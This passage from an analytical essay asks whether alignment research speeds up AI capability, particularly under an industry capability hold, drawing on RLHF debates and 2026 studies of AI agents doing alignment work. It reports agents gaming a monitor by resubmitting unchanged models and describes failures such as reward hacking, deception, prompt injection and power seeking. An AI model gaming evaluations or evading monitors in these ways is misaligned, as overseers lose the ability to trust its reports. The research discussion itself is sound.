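It is also unclear what a safety score measures. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, found that capability benchmarks with the same label rank models in similar orders, while safety benchmarks with the same label often don't. This disagreement doesn't make the safety benchmarks bad, because honesty or fairness may consist of several different things. But a model that gains 20 points on one honesty test may gain nothing on another, so whether a technique shows differential progress can depend on which test the researcher picked.

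### What alignment costs in performance, money and time

Comparing models trained with and without a technique measures its effect on capability more directly. Researchers often report the result as an alignment tax, a term that can cover more than lost performance. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who was then leading alignment research at OpenAI, divides it as follows:

- A *performance tax* is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned version of the model.
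- A *development tax* is the cost of researchers, computing power and human feedback.
- A *time-to-deployment tax* is the delay between finishing pretraining and having a model aligned enough to release.

Leike proposes measuring the performance tax by how much extra computing power the aligned model needs to match the unaligned one. If the aligned model always has to make two attempts and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it needs four attempts on a tenth of its tasks, the tax is 30%, because it makes three extra attempts on 10% of tasks. (Leike gives 40%, which also counts the first attempt.) He roughly guesses that InstructGPT's development tax was 5 to 20% of what GPT-3 cost to develop. OpenAI took about nine months for the first round of this training and about three for a later round, because it could reuse code and data.

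Under a capability hold, a safety technique that improves a model's performance, and so has a negative performance tax, creates a capability externality. Developers usually try to avoid a positive tax, which is a loss of performance, but it would leave more room under the limit.

RLHF can produce either. It lowered several of InstructGPT's benchmark scores, and in 2023 Yong Lin and colleagues studied the same kind of forgetting in open models. The more reward their models earned, the more ability they lost in areas such as translation and reading comprehension. The researchers compared several remedies and found that a very simple one worked well, which was to average the weights from before and after RLHF:

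new weight = α × (weight after RLHF) + (1 − α) × (weight before RLHF)

α sets how much of the RLHF training the model keeps, from none at 0 to all at 1. Values in between recovered much of the ability lost in RLHF but reduced reward somewhat, and varying α across the network's layers improved this trade-off further. A developer could use this method during a hold to recover performance without new training, but it would mostly restore abilities the model had before RLHF.

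Training a model to refuse harmful requests can make it less capable. In 2025 Tiansheng Huang and colleagues fine-tuned models that could already reason at length on examples of safe behaviour. The models became safer but worse at reasoning, a loss the researchers called a "safety tax". Training on short, direct refusals made the models refuse more reliably than training on examples with long reasoning, but it also harmed their reasoning more. A plausible explanation is that the short examples taught the models to think less on all tasks. This kind of alignment training would not push a model over a hold's capability limit, but developers would have little reason to favour it.

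A hold might make companies more willing to use alignment methods that lower performance. Leike, like Ouyang and colleagues, thinks competition discourages them from using such methods. If a hold kept every company at about the same level, rivals could not respond by releasing a much stronger model, although they could still compete below the limit. Leike also thinks the alignment tax matters less for models that do alignment research, since they don't have to win customers. If this research would cost 1% as much as developing the next AI system, a tax of 1,000% would raise that to 11%, which a company could still afford.

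### Training beneficial traits

The most informative recent measurement comes from OpenAI's *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether rewarding good behaviour in ordinary conversations would improve behaviour elsewhere. The researchers wrote descriptions of 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and care about irreversible harm. A language model combined these with 12 subject areas to generate difficult conversations, each with its own criteria for a good answer. A conversation might test whether the model corrects an unsupported medical claim, or whether it advises rolling out a risky software update in stages.

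They then trained two models from the same starting point with the same amount of computing power. The baseline received only OpenAI's standard reinforcement learning data. For the second model, the researchers replaced 5% of that data with the new conversations. The second model did better on 44 of 53 separate tests of alignment, safety and health advice, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. Its gains were statistically significant on 30 tests, and it did significantly worse on three.

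They also tested capability:

| Test | Baseline | With trait training | 95% interval for the difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 76.2% | +2.2 to +7.1 |
| HMMT (competition mathematics) | 66.2% | 71.0% | −1.1 to +10.7 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 23.4% | 30.5% | +4.8 to +9.4 |
| Instruction following | 16.4% | 17.6% | −3.5 to +5.9 |

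Jagadeesh and colleagues present these figures as reassurance that alignment training did not make the model less capable, but the figures should concern anyone enforcing a hold on measured performance. Replacing 5% of the training data with conversations about honesty and caution came with a gain of 7.1 points in software engineering, which is large for a model starting from 23.4%. The gains in mathematics and instruction following were small enough to be due to chance.

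It isn't clear why capability rose. Careful reasoning about uncertainty may help with hard science questions, and a model that cheats less may fix more software bugs. The comparison involves only two trained models, so part of the difference could also come from random variation between training runs. A control that used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness brought no significant alignment gains on a representative set of tests. This shows that the rewards for good traits caused the improvement in behaviour, but it doesn't show what caused the improvement in capability.

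How much of the 9.1-point gain on the alignment tests was differential depends on how much models normally gain on those tests for each point of capability, which nobody has measured. The four capability gains average about 4.5 points. If the normal rate were 2 points, they would account for roughly 8.9 points of the alignment gain, and almost none of it would be differential. If the rate were half a point, about 6.9 points would be. The lower rate seems more plausible, because the baseline had the same starting point and computing power, and the control suggests that rewarding usefulness does little for these scores.

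Part of the alignment gain came from refusing more often, which customers may dislike. In everyday conversations, refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. But on questions that both models answered, the trait-trained model still did better in 19 of 20 tests. A second experiment used only health conversations for the 5%, and the model improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On a test with coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, its score for not cheating rose from 13.6% to 40.0%.

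### Interpretability

Interpretability research tries to work out what a neural network is computing from its weights and internal activity. Most of it leaves the model unchanged. For example, finding a pattern of activity that appears when a model is lying could help researchers monitor the model, but would not make it better at anything.

The findings can still help people design better models. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic studied induction heads, small components that let language models continue patterns in a text. If a text contains "Mrs Dalloway" and later "Mrs" again, an induction head locates the word that followed the earlier "Mrs" and raises the probability of "Dalloway". The researchers argued that these heads account for much of a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt.

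Later that year, Daniel Fu and colleagues used this finding to design the H3 architecture. Standard language models use attention, which compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. State space models keep a running summary of the text, which takes much less computation for long texts, but they were worse at language. To find out why, Fu and colleagues gave them two small artificial tasks. One required the model to recall what had followed a special token earlier in the sequence, as an induction head does. The other, called associative recall, required it to remember several pairs of symbols.

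Existing state space models did poorly on these two tasks. The researchers designed H3 to store tokens and compare them across a sequence, and it solved both tasks. On ordinary web text, its perplexity was within 0.4 of a standard model's. A version that kept two attention layers had a perplexity 1.0 lower than the standard model's. The later Mamba architecture, which became popular as an alternative to attention that needs less compute, built on H3's design.

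This is a capability externality, and it came from research that had not trained a better model or tried to. But the influence was only partial, because associative recall was already a common test of memory in neural networks and researchers had been trying to improve state space models for other reasons. The results quoted here were also for small models. A hold that capped models' performance would stop a developer from using a better architecture to exceed the cap, but the design would still be available when the hold ended.

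Interpretability could affect capability more directly if developers used it in training. A tool that detected when a model was unsure of a proof step could serve as a grader, and would raise performance for the same reasons other good graders do.

### Evaluations and theory

Testing a model for deception or dangerous knowledge doesn't change the model, but it can affect later models because developers improve what they can measure. For example, GPQA was intended to support experiments on how people can supervise AI that knows more than they do, but by 2026 both OpenAI's researchers and Wang and colleagues were using it simply as a measure of capability. Developers have less to gain from training on tests of behaviour, such as whether a model exploits a loophole when it has the chance.

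Theoretical work, for example on the conditions under which an AI would let people shut it down, rarely affects how well a model performs. This is partly because developers have so far found few ways to apply theory to large models. Ren and colleagues regard alignment theory as a poor guide to research, because its intuitive arguments failed to predict which safety benchmarks would track capability. Their criticism is fair for using theory to pick benchmarks, but their study did not test whether theory can identify problems that no benchmark covers yet, and they accept that it can be useful for this.

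### Whether researchers should avoid capability externalities

Hendrycks and Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, argued about this online in the months after ChatGPT's release. Hendrycks thinks safety researchers should aim for work with as few capability externalities as possible. He accepts that a project with some externalities can be worthwhile, since the balance between safety and capability ultimately matters. But he doesn't trust researchers to judge that balance case by case. They are uncertain about the effects of their work and have large incentives to make models more capable, and competition encourages them to find reasons why doing so is good for safety. A rule to avoid measurable externalities is easier to follow and check, especially in a field with many researchers.

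He adds that capability research has no shortage of people or money, so safety researchers can leave it to others and later study the resulting models. They also have plenty of other work to do, including on transparency, anomaly detection, hidden backdoors in models and most kinds of resistance to attack. If one of these areas became the best way to raise general accuracy, capability researchers would quickly take it up, and safety researchers should then move to something else.

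Hendrycks applies the rule by dividing broad safety goals into parts. He and Mazeika split truthfulness into accuracy (having correct beliefs), calibration (having the right confidence in them) and honesty (reporting what one believes). A model that sincerely states the wrong date for a treaty is inaccurate but honest. If it concludes that its program still contains a bug but reports that the program works, it is dishonest, however well it programs. Hendrycks classes calibration and honesty as safety goals, but accuracy as a capability goal. He warns that an AI trained to find as much truth as possible would be a general research machine, which people would probably use to build more capable AI.

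Christiano agrees that safety researchers should be wary of deliberately building bigger models in order to study them sooner. But he thinks a rule against externalities would make them give up realistic approaches to safety, such as RLHF and work on robustness, in return for small delays. In his view, one unit of safety with no capability gain is worse than ten units of safety with one unit of capability, if both take the same effort. He would judge research by something like

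safety progress − X × acceleration of AI

where X is how many units of safety one unit of acceleration is worth. With his numbers, the project that brings both gains is worth 10 − X and the other is worth 1, so the first is better unless X is more than 9. He complained that people who worry about externalities had not offered reasonable estimates to support such a high price.

Christiano also doubts that useful safety work can avoid externalities. Machine learning progresses largely by solving existing problems, and customers have many of the same problems as safety researchers. Companies hesitate to deploy models that confidently state falsehoods, so a real advance in honesty would be worth a lot of money. Hendrycks replied that he does not count everything that makes AI valuable as general capability.

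Christiano and Hendrycks are partly talking about different things here, since Christiano is describing usefulness and Hendrycks is describing something close to measured performance. An honesty technique that made models easier to sell but no better at science or programming would support Christiano's point about commerce and still comply with a hold on performance. Hendrycks's distinction is therefore more helpful to someone designing a hold than to someone worried about investment in AI.

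If Christiano is right that the delays are small, he has the stronger argument about trade-offs in ordinary times. During a hold, though, the trade-off would depend on how close a developer's model was to the limit. A developer well below the limit could accept a few points of capability with little downside. If the model was just under the limit, one more point might breach the hold, and the developer might have to postpone even a very good alignment technique until someone found a way to apply it without raising capability.

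### The case for a negative tax

Some researchers go further than Christiano and regard capability gains from alignment as an advantage. *The case for a negative alignment tax* assumes that companies will build highly capable AI whatever anyone says. If an alignment technique also made models more capable, even a company with no interest in safety would have to adopt it to keep up. A technique that had no drawbacks but didn't improve capability would give such a company no reason to adopt it. The ideal technique would be so useful that nobody could compete without it, so the whole industry would move away from unsafe designs without any law requiring it.

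The same essay reports a survey of more than 100 grant-funded alignment researchers. About 70% disagreed that researchers should avoid alignment work that might also advance capability, and about 65% disagreed that the two goals are mutually exclusive. Respondents also overestimated their colleagues' hostility to capability research. Because the questions concerned the respondents' own work, their answers are better evidence of the field's attitudes than of who is right.

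One commenter on the essay noted that even if alignment work makes AI more useful on average, it may still be easier to build a dangerous transformative AI than a safe one. RLHF could improve today's assistants without narrowing that gap. Another commenter argued that RLHF removes only the bad behaviour that people recognise, so developers become more confident without having solved the problem. If that is right, wide adoption is weak evidence that a technique improves safety, because companies would adopt it for the capability gain whether or not it made AI safer.

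The argument is also strongest when nobody can make companies adopt safety measures. A hold would need institutions that could make companies comply with a capability limit, and those institutions could also require companies to use a safety technique with no commercial benefit. A negative tax would therefore be much less appealing under a hold, while its main disadvantage would remain.

### Whether low-externality work could be enough

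Premise 3 is doubtful if the goal is to catch and contain misbehaviour in models like today's. Interpretability, behavioural tests, monitoring, jailbreak resistance and checks on whether a model reports its actions truthfully all help with this, and none has to raise performance much. Together they might let a developer detect most serious misbehaviour, stop it, and decide not to release a model that shows too much of it.

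A developer that discovers its model is deceptive still has to train it differently, and OpenAI's work on beneficial traits suggests that even training aimed purely at good behaviour can raise scores in science and programming. That is only one experiment, and other safety training has lowered performance. The developer could instead discard the model and train another, but it would still need some idea of what to change.

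The larger job is to make a system trustworthy when it can do work that people can't check. Leike expected developers to need AI assistance to evaluate such work, and the better that assistance finds real mistakes, the more it can raise performance. Methods that add little capability might replace some of this assistance. If interpretability could reliably show that a model was trying to deceive people, developers would not have to catch every deception by checking the work. They would still need to find unintentional mistakes, including mistakes about what people want.

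Some research areas may also seem not to raise capability because they have not yet succeeded. An interpretability method good enough to explain why a model fails at a task would probably help its developer fix the failure, just as the work on induction heads helped Fu and colleagues. Interpretability has so far had little measurable effect on the strongest models, but that may change if the field makes the progress that a hold is supposed to allow.

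On the evidence so far, premise 3 is probably true for the larger job, though nobody has shown that it must be. But some safety work raises capability much less than other work. Researchers could do most of the detection and containment with hardly any capability gain, and use the techniques that raise capability more only where they need a model to behave better or need help judging its work. How much trouble that would cause for a hold depends on the size of the gains.

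## How much alignment research speeds up AI, in normal times and during a hold

Premise 4 is that alignment research would greatly raise capability even if developers stopped all other capability research. Much of the evidence concerns RLHF, whose inventors and critics argued in early 2023 about how much it had sped up the arrival of advanced AI.

### The dispute over RLHF

Shortly after ChatGPT's release, Christiano defended his work on RLHF, arguing that other people would have built it without him. After talking to people at OpenAI before he started, he saw no realistic chance that everyone would overlook using reinforcement learning on language models. He expected RLHF to matter more as models improved, but by then even more people would have had a reason to develop it.

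Christiano also thought companies could have managed without RLHF for a while. In his view, supervised fine-tuning on good dialogues worked nearly as well, and cruder fixes could handle the most obvious problems. Two OpenAI models allow a rough comparison. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning, including on answers that people had rated highly, and text-davinci-003 with RLHF. Christiano had seen side-by-side tests that suggested a real but modest difference.

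Finally, Christiano expected safety researchers' accidental contribution to capability to be a small part of the total. They were a small part of the field and weren't trying to speed it up, and each extra person adds less when many are already working on the same thing. A critic objected that capability progress is much easier than alignment progress. Christiano answered that this would make capability researchers more productive too, so it wouldn't change the safety researchers' share.

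Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where much AI safety discussion takes place, found this hard to reconcile with ChatGPT's success. He guessed that ChatGPT was worth about $10 billion of investment in capability research, because it had started a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value. He attributed most of that effect to RLHF, which he saw as the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He added that Anthropic was the only other capability-focused lab to have set up its own RLHF system in the years between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. When analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in two months, he raised his estimate of its impact by half.

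Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than it had seemed once they compared numbers. Habryka put total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, including spending inside companies such as Google, so $10 billion was 2% to 5% of it. Christiano was happy to accept an increase of that size. He guessed it would speed up the arrival of AI that can match people at most work by one or two weeks, which is close to 2% to 5% of a year. Overall, he thought not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed such AI by one to four weeks.

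Habryka replied that this money would speed up AI three to five times as much as the average dollar, because more of it would go to companies aiming directly at general AI. Multiplying 2% to 5% of a year by three to five gives roughly 3 to 13 weeks. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race between companies much more than this.

These estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole, and RLHF accounts for only part of its effect. One participant thought the excitement came mainly from the free and convenient chat interface. Another, who had tried both ChatGPT and text-davinci-002, found ChatGPT far better at conversation. But the estimates may leave out some later effects of RLHF, such as the training systems that companies later adapted for reasoning models.

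### Whether it matters that someone else would have done it

One critic argued that Christiano's work on RLHF either made no difference, because others would have built it anyway, or made AI more dangerous by making it more capable. Christiano replied that most work in science and engineering matters because it makes things happen sooner or differently. By the critic's logic, scaling up language models had no effect on AI either, since someone would have done it eventually. And if RLHF did speed up AI, one would still have to weigh that harm against its benefits.

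The reply is sound, but it applies to harms as well as benefits. If Christiano's work gave safety researchers RLHF a year early, it also gave companies better products that much sooner. He can't count the whole year as a benefit and dismiss the harm because others were about to build RLHF anyway.

Christiano also argued that avoiding RLHF would at best have created an overhang, or unused potential that someone could later exploit quickly. A reader replied that avoiding RLHF would still be better if everyone then agreed not to rush ahead.

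### What would settle the dispute

A rough formula for the speed-up is

speed-up = T × (1 − s) × w

where T is how much earlier RLHF arrived because of safety researchers, s is the share of its benefit that the best substitute would have provided in the meantime, and w is the share of AI progress that depended on this benefit.

Some invented numbers show how the two sides could reach their estimates. If RLHF came a year early, a tenth of AI progress depended on it, and a substitute would have provided 80% of its benefit, the speed-up is 1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 years, or about a week. If three tenths of progress depended on RLHF and a substitute would have provided only 20% of its benefit, the speed-up is 1 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 years, or about three months.

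The most important unknown is T, how much later another team would have built an equivalent. If T is one month, the speed-up can't be more than a month, whatever the other two numbers are. Christiano pointed out that John Schulman's team at OpenAI had built ChatGPT. Habryka thought this was weak evidence that RLHF was inevitable, because Schulman was also partly motivated by safety. Habryka would have found RLHF teams at organisations with no connection to Christiano stronger evidence.

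Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) note in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* that Meta's Llama 2-Chat used more than 1.4 million human preference comparisons. Meta released the model in July 2023, eight months after ChatGPT, so a large company could clearly build RLHF quickly once it wanted to. But Meta could follow OpenAI's published method and had seen ChatGPT's success. Developing the method independently may have taken much longer.

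Direct preference optimisation, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, gives some later evidence about substitutes for RLHF. It trains a model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It became popular, so developers could get much of RLHF's benefit with a simpler method. But the researchers derived it from RLHF's objective, and it needs the same kind of data. One participant in the 2023 discussion pointed out that even text-davinci-002 had learned from human ratings. If "RLHF" means any training on people's judgements, none of these methods shows what companies would have done without it.

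Habryka thought Microsoft's Bing chatbot was a better test. The chatbot behaved aggressively towards users in February 2023, and an outside observer guessed that Microsoft had trained it with supervised methods instead of RLHF. Habryka concluded that the best substitute for RLHF produced a chatbot nobody could sell, and predicted that Microsoft would need RLHF to fix it. His conclusion depends on the guess about Microsoft's training being correct.

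RLHF spread rapidly in 2023, so safety researchers probably did not bring it forward by many years. One or two years is still plausible, because few groups had applied it to large language models before OpenAI published InstructGPT. This evidence is consistent with both Christiano's estimate and Habryka's.

### What a hold changes

Christiano's reasons for expecting a small effect apply to normal times. During a hold, other companies would have stopped their capability research, so they would not be about to make the same discovery. Safety researchers would also no longer be a small part of the field. Some capability researchers would probably join them, and companies could give them the computers and AI agents previously used for capability research.

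Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI capability normally grows by 100 units a year and alignment research supplies 3 of them. If a hold stops the work behind the other 97 and nothing else changes, capability still grows by 3 units a year.

Now suppose that 5% of researchers worked on alignment before the hold, and half of the others join them. Alignment then has 52.5% of the original workforce, or about ten times as many people as before. If effort rises tenfold, the yearly gain is

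3 × 10^a

where a describes how quickly returns diminish. If the gain is proportional to effort, a is 1 and capability grows by 30 units a year, equal to about three and a half months of normal progress. If the gain follows the square root of effort, a is 0.5 and capability grows by about 9.5 units, or five weeks of normal progress.

Both figures are much larger than 3, so alignment's small share of progress in normal times understates what it would add during a hold. They are also much smaller than 100. Alignment research effort would have to rise about 33-fold to replace all the lost growth if returns were proportional, or more than 1,100-fold if returns grew with the square root of effort.

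Models of ordinary AI research give some idea of which figure is more realistic. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, considers a simple model in which research labour and computing power for experiments are equally important. Progress is then proportional to

√(labour × compute)

Ten times as much labour with the same computing power multiplies progress by about 3.2, which gives the 9.5 units. Ten times as much of both multiplies it by 10, which gives the 30. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a similar model, with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. In that model, a tenfold rise in labour alone would bring the yearly gain to 10.6 units.

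So it matters a good deal whether companies move their computers, as well as their staff, to alignment research. The comparison is only an analogy, because Cotra and Tadepalli modelled research meant to raise capability, while the capability gains here are side effects of alignment research.

### What could make the gains larger or smaller

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Invented assumption | Yearly gain with proportional returns | Yearly gain with square-root returns |
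|---|---|---|
| Effort rises tenfold | 30 | 9.5 |
| Effort only triples | 9 | 5.2 |
| Effort rises thirtyfold | 90 | 16.4 |
| Effort rises tenfold, but half the work has a tenth of the usual effect on capability | 16.5 | 5.2 |
| Effort rises tenfold, and alignment research was really producing 6 units a year | 60 | 19 |

Alignment effort might only triple if most capability researchers moved to products, took other jobs or had the wrong skills. Cotra notes that a team of ten gets less than ten times as much done per hour as one person, and newcomers would need time to learn the field. AI agents could make the increase larger, since a company can make many copies of them at once.

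Choosing alignment techniques that do little to raise capability would reduce the capability gains. In the table, half the work has the usual effect on capability and the other half has a tenth of it, so the average is 55% of the usual effect. A company could also do the opposite and pick alignment projects because they raise capability, which is a problem for the rules of a hold.

The last row covers gains that someone else would have found. Suppose alignment researchers normally discover techniques worth 6 units a year, but capability researchers would have found 3 units' worth of them in the same year anyway. Alignment research then adds only 3 units in normal times. During a hold, nobody else is looking for these techniques, so alignment research adds all 6 units.

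This effect could be even larger if all researchers draw on the same pool of ideas. Suppose they are all equally good at raising capability, and total progress is normally 100 units a year and grows with the square root of their combined effort. If alignment researchers make up 3% of that effort, removing them in normal times would reduce progress by about 1.5 units a year. Working alone during a hold, they would produce 100 × √0.03, or about 17 units a year, and with ten times the effort, about 55. This assumes that alignment researchers are looking for the same discoveries as capability researchers, which is far from true, but it shows that diminishing returns don't always keep the gains small. If the diminishing returns come from crowding, a hold reduces them because capability researchers stop competing for the same discoveries.

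The gains may also shrink as a hold goes on. Researchers usually find the easy ideas first. A developer can teach a model to follow instructions it already understands, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT, but only once, and today's models have already had years of post-training. Unless researchers can train new pretrained models under the limit, they may run out of latent ability to draw out, although long reinforcement learning runs might still add new ability.

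Whether a gain of 9.5 or 30 units a year is "large" depends on how far the strongest model is below the hold's limit. If it is 10 units below, a gain of 30 units a year would reach the limit in four months, and a gain of 9.5 in a little over a year. If developers are already at the limit, even a gain of 3 units is too much. Premise 4 is plausible when the gap is small, but nobody has measured how much of current capability growth comes from alignment research, so the 3-unit figure could easily be several times too high or too low.

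### AI agents as alignment researchers

Companies can move AI agents to alignment research only if the agents are good at it. Chen and colleagues tested this at Anthropic in August 2026. They had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten alignment failures that researchers can already measure, each in a small open model with 2 to 7 billion weights.

Four agents first surveyed the published research on a failure. Five others then worked on the failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each one proposed a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and submitted its code to an AI monitor. If the monitor approved, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics chip. A separate program scored the result and shared it with the other agents. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or train on the tests.

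For each test, Chen and colleagues calculated the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A model that went from 40% to 70% would have closed half the gap to 100%. The score for each failure was the geometric mean of the results on three to five tests. A geometric mean penalises uneven results, so an agent couldn't do well by fixing the failure on just one test. For example, closing 90% of the gap on one test and 10% on another gives 30%, while an ordinary average would give 50%.

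*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), an earlier version of the same study, gives these results for the best methods.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the goal | 96% |
| Deception | Says things it knows are false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data or tool output | 79% |
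| Jailbreaks | Helps with harmful requests in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information when it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert steps to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that the source it was given does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
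| Sycophancy | Gives in to the user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The improvements carried over to a test the agents never saw, and to models up to 4.7 times as large. The trained models also did better on almost every version of a simulated conversation in which another AI tried to provoke the failure.

Chen and colleagues also gave 28 experienced safety researchers up to eight hours each to propose ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures the researchers worked on, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. This comparison overstates the agents' advantage, because they could keep revising their methods while the researchers submitted an idea once. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. Anthropic reports that the agents' best method did 20% better on deception than the best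 human proposal.

The cost difference matters more for a hold. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the computers used for training, and the researchers received $150 an hour, so the same money bought about 38 times as many hours of agent work. Starting agents with a human idea didn't improve their results, so at least on these problems, the number of human researchers would not limit how many agents a company could use.

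Another experiment was closer to what companies would do during a hold. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, it found a set of around 2,400 examples that brought the model's alignment score to 65%; the released version scored 72%. A model below a hold's limit might therefore be able to help align one at the limit. But the score covered only the same ten failures, so it doesn't show that this training could replace the full process.

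### Whether the agents' work raised capability

Chen and colleagues measured capability in the small models mainly to catch methods that damaged it. They gave each model 300 questions from MMLU, 200 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, and 200 prompts from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. They rejected a method only if the 95% interval for one of its scores was entirely below the original model's interval, and they set no upper limit on capability.

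For the best methods, MMLU scores stayed level or rose on eight of the ten failures, and GSM8K scores on seven. Fixing reward hacking lowered the GSM8K score by 10 points. IFEval scores fell on all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. None of these drops was large enough to fail the check, but the tests were so short that the check could miss a drop of 11 points or more.

These results show no sign of a large general gain in capability. If anything, the models got worse at following instructions. But short tests can miss small gains as easily as small losses, and Chen and colleagues did not test programming or long tasks. Software engineering would be the most useful area to test, because it is where OpenAI's training in beneficial traits produced its largest gain. The agents also had no incentive to raise capability, because once they passed the check, their scores depended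 only on safety.

Like an RLHF system, this setup could also serve capability research. An agent that tries training methods until a safety score goes up could do the same with a programming score if someone changed the tests.

The monitor found agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting an unchanged model and hoping for a luckier score. Chen and colleagues warn that agents that tried harder to avoid detection could manipulate the tests. They also expect slower progress on failures that appear only when an agent works for days, because each experiment would take much longer. Agents might then improve capability faster than alignment, because feedback on capability is easier to get.

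### How much AI labour could matter

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence that AI labour can change the pace of research at a leading company. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. This estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

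Cotra infers that doubling the pace of progress would take a much larger increase in research labour, perhaps tenfold by now, because labour is only one input and new ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold. Tadepalli thinks AI explains less than half of the acceleration. He argues that a company whose researchers had become more productive would also have bought more computing power for their experiments, which would explain much of the rest.

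If Cotra is roughly right, AI already does the equivalent of about nine tenths of the research labour at Anthropic. A company could assign much of that labour to alignment in a day, without hiring or retraining anyone, which makes a tenfold rise in alignment effort quite realistic. But the AI labour would not multiply the gains in the invented example a second time, because AI agents already help produce the 100 units of normal growth.

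The agents' effect on capability would then depend on which alignment problems they worked on. Chen and colleagues' agents reduced specific kinds of bad behaviour with no clear gain in general ability. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents work on training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision, and these agents also outperformed human researchers. Progress on that problem, like other work on scalable oversight, could also raise performance.

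## How capability gains made during a hold could weaken or support it

Capability gains from alignment research can bring a hold closer to either success or failure, whereas premise 5 is that they weaken it. A hold fails if developers exceed the limit or abandon the agreement before solving the problem it was meant to give them time to solve. It succeeds if they meet the agreed conditions for raising the limit and then raise it.

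For example, suppose that no model may pass a capability threshold until outside evaluators can reliably detect deception. The hold has failed if a company secretly passes the threshold in the second year. If researchers instead develop a reliable test that year and the evaluators accept it, the hold ends just as early but has achieved its purpose.

### Crossing the limit

A gain weakens a hold most directly when it pushes a model over the limit. This requires a limit that covers the kind of capability the training changes, and a model that was already close to that limit. Suppose the limit is 100 points on some index, a developer's best model scores 96, and a new alignment technique adds 6. The aligned model would score 102 and breach the hold.

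The developer could instead apply the technique to a weaker model that scores 92 and end up with an aligned model at 98. The gain then uses up room under the limit that the developer would otherwise have filled with more pretraining or skill training. If the limit covers only pretraining loss, the developer doesn't need to do this, but Kaplan's warning about heavy reinforcement learning on smaller pretrained models applies.

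A breach can also leave the world safer. If danger is capability multiplied by misbehaviour, as Amodei suggests, a technique that raises capability by 6% and reduces misbehaviour by 30% cuts danger by about a quarter (1.06 × 0.70 ≈ 0.74). But nobody can measure either quantity that precisely, and other members of the agreement can check a benchmark score much more easily than a claim about misbehaviour. They may see only that a competitor went over the limit, and decide to do the same.

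### Gains that accumulate

A developer at the limit can study techniques on small models without applying them to its strongest one. The improvements accumulate, and the developer can use them all at once when the limit rises. Suppose AI normally gains 100 units of capability a year, and alignment research during a two-year hold finds techniques worth 10 units a year. The first model trained afterwards could jump by 20 units, or about ten weeks of ordinary progress.

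Techniques saved up during a hold could cause a sudden jump in capability when the limit is lifted, if they still work on stronger models and their effects add up. The jump would be dangerous mainly because researchers would have had no chance to study the models in between. It might be small, though, compared with the jump from two years of better chips, which companies would also have waiting. Some of the saved techniques would also make the new model behave better, though nobody would have tried them on a model that strong. Raising the limit in steps, as Altman and Brockman propose, would spread the jump out and let researchers test the techniques at each step.

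### The reward for breaking the agreement

If alignment research makes AI products more valuable, developers may have more to gain by cheating. A company that cares only about money has a reason to break the agreement if

B − C > q × F

where B is what it would earn by breaking the agreement, C is what it would earn by complying, q is the chance of getting caught, and F is the penalty. Suppose a company would earn $100 billion by complying and $130 billion by selling a model above the limit. If it has a 50% chance of getting caught and paying $80 billion, the extra $30 billion is less than the expected penalty of $40 billion, so the company complies.

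Suppose a new alignment technique makes every model worth 50% more. The company would then earn $150 billion by complying and $195 billion by cheating. The difference grows from $30 billion to $45 billion, so cheating now pays. If the technique instead adds $50 billion to the value of both models, the difference stays at $30 billion and the temptation doesn't change. If it adds more value to the permitted model than to the forbidden one, cheating becomes less attractive.

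The worry therefore assumes that alignment adds more value to stronger models and that the penalty stays the same. The first assumption is plausible, since a company could charge more for a very capable agent if customers could trust it to work unsupervised. But a penalty such as losing the right to sell AI would grow with the value of the products.

Gains can also make a hold easier to comply with. InstructGPT showed that a company can offer a much better product without a larger pretrained model. If products kept improving during a hold, customers would have less reason to want the limit lifted, and investors could still earn a return. This works best when models below the limit have a lot of ability that developers haven't yet brought out.

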